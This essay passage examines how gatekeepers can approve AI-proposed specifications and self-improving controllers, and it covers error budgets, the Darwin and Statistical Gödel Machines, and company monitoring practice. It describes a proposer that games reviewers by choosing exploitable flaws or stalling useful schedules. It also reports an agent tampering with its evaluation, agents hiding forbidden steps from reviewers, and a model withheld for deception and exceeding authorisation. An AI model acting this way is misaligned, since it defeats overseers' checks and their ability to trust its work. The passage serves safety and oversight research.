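Meter readings cannot show whether 9.5 MWh is an acceptable limit. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two versions differ. If the new version loosened the limit, such a case would be a schedule that only the new version allows, together with its predicted effects. Ammann also proposes using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a specification, most usefully outcomes that satisfy it but would distress the people affected.

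Such examples can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in the text. An engineer might approve the rule "the average cell temperature must stay below 45 °C" without noticing the word "average". If 999 cells are at 40 °C and one is at 90 °C, the average is only 40.05 °C, so the rule is satisfied. The engineer would reject the rule after seeing that example.

Another proposal is for AI to write a specification in small modules, each of which a person approves. This makes the specification manageable to review, but modules that look right separately can still be wrong together. One module might define "temperature" as the average over all cells, while another sets a limit of 45 °C on "temperature" that was meant for each cell. Reviewers therefore need to check how the modules use each other's definitions. Specifications written by people also need many revisions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*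 reports that the verification of seL4 took extensive revision to make the specification match the intended behaviour.

Existing tools often revise a formal model until it passes. *PAT-Agent* (2025) rewrites a model up to five times, until the checker's results match what the user expected. In *Event-B Agent* (2026), a language model can respond to a failed proof by changing either the proof or the model. This helps when the failure comes from a drafting mistake. But when a gatekeeper cannot prove a schedule safe, the schedule may be dangerous. A tool that could keep editing the model until the proof succeeded might remove the dangerous behaviour from the model without making the schedule any safer.

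The overview in *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) describes control systems that change their assumptions or goals while running and then compute a new controller. A gatekeeper should apply different rules to these two changes. It can approve a weaker assumption by proof, because that widens the model, but a weaker safety goal loosens the specification.

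*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) describes software that may automatically fix syntax errors in models of security protocols, but any change to the protocol's meaning, the attacker's powers or the property to be proved goes back to the user. A gatekeeper could also automatically approve stricter specifications and wider world models if it first proves that they allow nothing it would previously have rejected and that the default still works. People would decide on all other changes.

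### How accurate AI-written specifications are

People would need to review these changes carefully, because AI systems still make many mistakes when writing specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing specifications for 164 short programming problems. A specification passed if it provably accepted every correct example, about 756 per problem, and an AI prover could not show that it also accepted any of ten wrong examples. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28 per cent of the problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on about 1 per cent.

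These figures understate how often the specifications were right. With the same prover, only 30 per cent of the specifications written by human experts passed the test on correct examples, so many failures came from the prover. Others came from invalid syntax, which is harmless because a gatekeeper would reject the file. Models released since then may also do better.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a language for describing software systems. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6 per cent of 650 attempts produced specifications that passed an automatic checker. The other three methods produced no specifications that passed, partly because of file and configuration errors.

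A wrong specification that passes its checks is more dangerous for a gatekeeper than one that fails them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a program that may not have met it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were faulty. A correct specification should make verification fail for a faulty program, but some of the models' specifications let faulty programs pass. Some of these specifications were too weak to detect the fault, and others described what the faulty program did instead of the required behavior. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem. An AI that drafts a specification for a gatekeeper should therefore not see the outputs that the gatekeeper will check against it.

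Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, studied whether AI can detect wrong specifications. In one of their examples, a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their tests include 182 deliberately defective specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all of them still pass verification.

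Amster and colleagues' tool uses two AI models. One translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, so the requirement cannot influence the translation. The other compares the translation with the requirement. The tool's score is the average of the share of correct specifications it accepts and the share of wrong ones it catches. Across four formal languages, it scored 88 to 93 per cent, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for a single model that saw both texts.

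Most of the tool's improvement over a better-informed single model came from accepting more correct specifications. In Lean, the tool caught 88 per cent of the wrong ones, while the single model caught 96 per cent when it had a list of common errors and harmless rewordings. A gatekeeper's designers might prefer the single model for Lean, since a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time but a missed error may let dangerous schedules through. In Dafny, the tool caught 94.5 per cent, missing about ten of the 182 wrong specifications.

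### Choosing a flaw that passes

Those tests used errors that nobody had designed to fool the reviewer. A capable proposer could keep writing flawed patches until one passes. If each has an independent 5.5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 50 will pass is 94 per cent. Limiting the number of submissions helps only if the proposer cannot test its patches beforehand. A proposer with a copy of the reviewing model could discard the failures privately and submit only a patch that passed.

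The proposer can also choose which flaw to include. A reviewer might miss both a rule that uses the average temperature and one that ignores the battery for a few seconds at midnight. The proposer would pick whichever it could exploit later.

Requiring a unique answer limits how much the contained AI can communicate through its solutions, but this doesn't work well for specifications. As Yang and colleagues note, a specification has no single correct form. Even if people agreed on a writing style, the proposer could still choose between different limits, definitions and exceptions.

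Selection is less dangerous when the gatekeeper can prove that the new specification is stricter or the new model wider. Even a flawed patch of this kind lets through nothing that was previously blocked. The proposer could still use it to block useful schedules, perhaps until the frustrated owner agrees to loosen the limits. But the owner can see this happening and restore the old specification and model, which are still available.

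For narrower models and looser specifications, the engineers could run the old and new gatekeepers side by side for a trial period and examine each schedule that only the new one would release. This would catch many accidental errors. But a proposer with information about the trial could wait until it ended before submitting a schedule that used a flaw in the new gatekeeper.

It would be safer for people and weaker AI systems to write any patch that would let the gatekeeper approve more proposals, just as Dalrymple proposes that they write the questions the contained AI answers. They would use measurements that the proposer neither selected nor processed. The proposer might still find and exploit a mistake in their work, but it could not choose which mistakes they made.

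## Whether the guarantee survives a long chain of approvals

Even if people write the riskiest patches themselves, a gatekeeper will sometimes approve a bad change, and that change can affect later approvals. Suppose the gatekeeper at the solar farm approves a new controller every week, and each approval independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake. The chance that the first 100 approvals include no mistake is

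0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The arithmetic for a chain of approvals is the same as for a controller's risk at each step of operation, but a bad controller stays in place and may help design the next one.

A smaller fixed error rate would only delay the decline.

### A budget for errors

The designers can instead shrink the permitted risk from one approval to the next, as Goodall's shield does from step to step. With a total of 1 per cent, the first approval might get half, the second half of what remains, and so on:

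0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 1%.

The chance of at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the chances of a mistake at each approval. If the first approval is allowed a 0.5 per cent chance and each later one half the chance of the one before, the total stays within 1 per cent however long the chain becomes. The twentieth approval is then allowed a chance of 1 per cent divided by 2²⁰, or about one in 105 million.

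More testing can reduce the risk that a bad controller passes by luck. Suppose a bad controller fails on at least 1 per cent of simulated days, and the gatekeeper approves a controller only if it passes on every day tested. If each approval is allowed half the risk of the one before, the first needs 528 simulated days and the twentieth needs 1,838, because each halving adds only about 69 days. These figures assume that the simulator shows every failure that would happen at the solar farm. If there is one chance in 1,000 that it leaves out an important fault, simulating more days won't bring the risk down to the one in 105 million allowed for the twentieth approval.

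Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a schedule whose shares shrink more slowly. If the total is δ, approval number k gets δ/[k(k + 1)]. These shares also add up to δ, but with a total of 1 per cent, the twentieth approval gets about one in 42,000.

The risk is different with proofs. If the theory T, the checker and the world model are all correct, the gatekeeper can approve any number of changes without a mistake. If the checker has a flaw, it is present at every approval. If an unchanging checker has a 1 per cent chance of containing such a flaw, the chance is still 1 per cent over the whole chain. The designers can't reduce that risk by dividing it among the approvals, and a longer chain gives the proposer more time to find the flaw.

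### When one mistake leads to others

The figure of 37 per cent came from assuming that a mistake doesn't affect later checks. Suppose instead that the first bad change weakens the tests, so that every later approval has a 20 per cent chance of being a mistake. The chance of getting through 100 approvals without a mistake is still 37 per cent, because the tests stay intact until the first mistake. But the expected number of mistakes rises from one to about eight, and it could be far higher if the first bad change replaced the checker.

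The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement process may relax the criteria for accepting changes. Guarantees about the old process then need to be rechecked.

A change can also undermine a safeguard without altering it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives two examples from robotics. An updated controller may violate the assumptions behind a safety guard, and a new reset routine may no longer return the robot to a safe starting position. At the solar farm, a runtime gatekeeper's calculation might rely on the battery never charging at more than 4 MW. If an approved upgrade allows 6 MW, the calculation is wrong even though nobody has changed the gatekeeper's code.

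A long chain of approvals can also fail because small losses add up. Suppose the gatekeeper accepts any controller that runs the cells at most 0.1 °C hotter than the controller it replaces. After 100 replacements, the cells could be 10 °C hotter. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with studying this problem in 2021 for medical prediction software, where it is known as bio-creep. The gatekeeper can prevent it by comparing every controller with the same 45 °C limit.

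Conservative changes to a verifier don't cause this drift. If the second checker accepts only what the first theory could prove, and each later checker accepts only what the one before it would accept, then the hundredth checker also accepts only what the first theory could prove, provided that every proof in the chain is correct.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Milawa's eleven levels form a chain of approvals by proof. Current AI agents that rewrite their own code accept changes on evidence instead. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It repeats four steps:

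1. It selects coding agents from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Each selected agent changes its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agents on programming problems.
4. It adds the ones that still work to the archive and discards the rest.

The archive keeps many lines of descent, so the search can return to an older agent when a newer line stops improving. The agents cannot change how the system selects parents or maintains the archive.

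The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. In one experiment, an agent raised its score by tampering with part of the evaluation.

These scores are evidence that the agents became better programmers, but the method places no limit on the chance of accepting a harmful change. Some later systems also remove the fixed part. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure that modifies them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This takes the longer chain into account, but it measures the descendants' performance rather than their safety.

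### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues combine testing with an error budget. In their Statistical Gödel Machine, a mistake means accepting a change that doesn't improve the average score on a chosen task. The machine handles each proposed change as follows:

1. It freezes the new version, the current version and the scoring rule.
2. It reserves a share of the error budget before seeing any results.
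3. It compares the two versions on fresh examples.
4. It installs the new version only if the evidence is strong enough for that share.

One way to measure the evidence is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, example by example, that the new version will do better. If the new version is no better, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of the fortune ever reaching £1/α is at most α. With a total budget of 5 per cent and the gentler schedule, the tenth test's share, α, is 0.05/110, so the gambler has to turn £1 into £2,200 for the new version to pass.

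If the total budget is δ, the probability that the machine never makes a mistake is at least 1 − δ. The proof holds even if the approvals depend on one another, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it. An accepted change must therefore not be able to interfere with later tests. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, access to the test data and the budget record in a protected layer, and any change to this layer needs a separate justification.

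One test involved choosing settings for a program that calculates integrals, using 2,000 chains of 40 proposals each. When the machine accepted any change that did better on eight trial comparisons, 76.5 per cent of the chains included a mistake. The full procedure let no mistakes through, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule, which allowed a 5 per cent error at every test, also made no mistakes and needed fewer comparisons than the full procedure. The careful comparison helped here, but there is no sign that shrinking the allowed error from test to test did.

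In simulations with noisy results, the budget reduced the share of chains with a mistake from between 3.4 and 4.0 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. However, nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that had no effect. The chains also ended with lower scores, partly because the machine refused more of the useful changes. One small but real improvement had a 28.7 per cent chance of acceptance at a fixed 5 per cent error rate, but a 4.6 per cent chance at the error rate the budget allowed for the tenth test.

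Wu and colleagues also used the procedure to train an image classifier. The procedure accepted a lower learning rate that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, then rejected a second change that made almost no difference. Two decisions are too few to test the bound.

The guarantee covers only the average score. A new battery controller could count as an improvement because it earns slightly more on ordinary days, even if it causes a fire once in fifty years. Wu and colleagues point out that their result does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

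### Bounded risk and continued improvement

A gatekeeper could stay within any error budget by refusing everything. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore sets two requirements. If δₙ is the chance of accepting the nth change when it is unsafe, and TPRₙ is the chance of accepting it when it is beneficial, then:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … must be finite, and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + … must be infinite.

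The first requirement limits the total risk, and the second keeps the system improving. The paper argues that the two conflict under the error budgets designers are likely to use, most strongly when δₙ shrinks as a power of n.

Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result that shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose no set of test results is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good change as for a useless one. Then a gatekeeper that accepts a useless change with probability α accepts a good one with probability at most 1,000α. If all the values of α add up to 1 per cent, the gatekeeper can be expected to approve at most ten changes over the system's whole life.

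The gatekeeper can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence for each new approval, as the battery tests do by adding 69 simulated days each time. Proofs also avoid it, because as long as T and the world model are correct, a sound checker never accepts an unsafe change, however many good ones it accepts.

### How AI companies approve changes now

AI companies already use AI systems to help build new ones, but people still supervise the work. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". In 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research, its model Claude does most of a task and a person supervises, according to the company's measurements from the same month. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building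 AI surging*.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

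An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to approving a chain of changes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent ways to train smaller models out of faults such as deception. Each method went through several checks:

- Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. Approval applied only to that exact code, so any edit required a new review.
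- A separate program tested the trained model. It would not score a model whose training code lacked approval.
- The program rejected a method if the model became clearly worse at general tasks.
- The researchers also ran a test that the agents had never seen, with its data stored where the agents could not read it.

The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. They also improved scores on the hidden tests for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of about 1,600 transcripts, including attempts to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. The reviewer and the agents were the same model, so they may miss the same problems.

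The test of general ability could also allow the gradual losses described above. It rejects a method only if the new model's margin of error lies entirely below the original's. That is reasonable for one round of training, but losses too small to detect could add up over many rounds.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which matters if each model will train the next.

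OpenAI is moving towards safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its September post, which covers only reinforcement learning, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, attacking its own sandboxes to find gaps, storing records where agents can't alter them, and using monitors that can pause a training run automatically.

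By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also brought in outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

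All these checks are tests, reviews, monitoring or restrictions on access, not formal proofs that a new model is safe. In an earlier document on safety cases, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible". It proposed aiming for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the chance of catastrophe.

OpenAI later proposed that developers show their safeguards are good enough before building a more powerful system, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This would address the danger that each new system is harder to check than the last, but only if the evidence about monitoring is reliable.

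### A checker that never changes

The most direct way to stop one mistake from weakening later checks is to send every proposal to the same original checker. A bad controller might propose worse controllers, but it could not make them easier to approve. The Statistical Gödel Machine's protected layer and the fixed part of the Darwin Gödel Machine both work this way.

If the checker is permanent, the designers have to keep it out of the system's reach and accept its limitations. A gatekeeper that stayed at Milawa's first level, for example, would reject some useful changes because their proofs were too large to check. If the checker relies on tests, the proposer may learn over time to pass them without becoming safer. A permanent checker also keeps its bugs. When people fix a bug, they are choosing a new root for the chain of approvals, and they cannot rely on the old checker to approve it.

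The world model can become inaccurate even if the checker stays fixed. For example, the hundredth controller may run an ageing battery that no longer behaves like the one in the model.

### Approvals that expire

The designers can also use the time-limited approvals that Dalrymple and colleagues allow. Suppose each monthly update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a flaw, and each monthly review has a 90 per cent chance of finding any existing flaw. The chance that the system contains a flaw just after an update then settles at about 1.1 per cent, instead of rising towards certainty.

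Repeated review works only if later reviews can find what the first one missed. Repeating the same test on the same system may give the same wrong answer. In July 2026, OpenAI had to create new tests after a model built for long tasks behaved in ways that the existing ones hadn't caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access, based the new tests on the failures, added more monitoring and then restored limited access.

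The work of rechecking grows with the number of approved systems. If checking a controller takes six hours, one computer can recheck about 120 controllers a month, with no time left for new ones. Continuous monitoring also takes substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it watches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reviewers' time may run out before computing power does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers respond by checking less carefully, making approvals expire often could increase the error rate.

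### Returning to an earlier version

If the designers keep a copy of every approved version, they can restore one from before a mistake. This works only if they can notice the mistake and the current system can't alter the copies.

Going back to an earlier model is easiest before release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The company lost some of the work on that version but kept the base model. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI hopes to train new versions from it.

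A mistake takes more work to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose the gatekeeper approves a bad change at step 40 and an engineer discovers it at step 100. The 60 later changes may depend on it, and their certificates are no longer good evidence if the bad change weakened the checks. The engineers have to discard those changes or approve them again using the checker from step 39. The restored controller may also be out of date if somebody has since replaced the battery's cells.

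Restoring the software doesn't reverse the effects of the bad version. Overheated cells stay damaged, and any controllers it installed at neighbouring sites keep running until somebody finds them.
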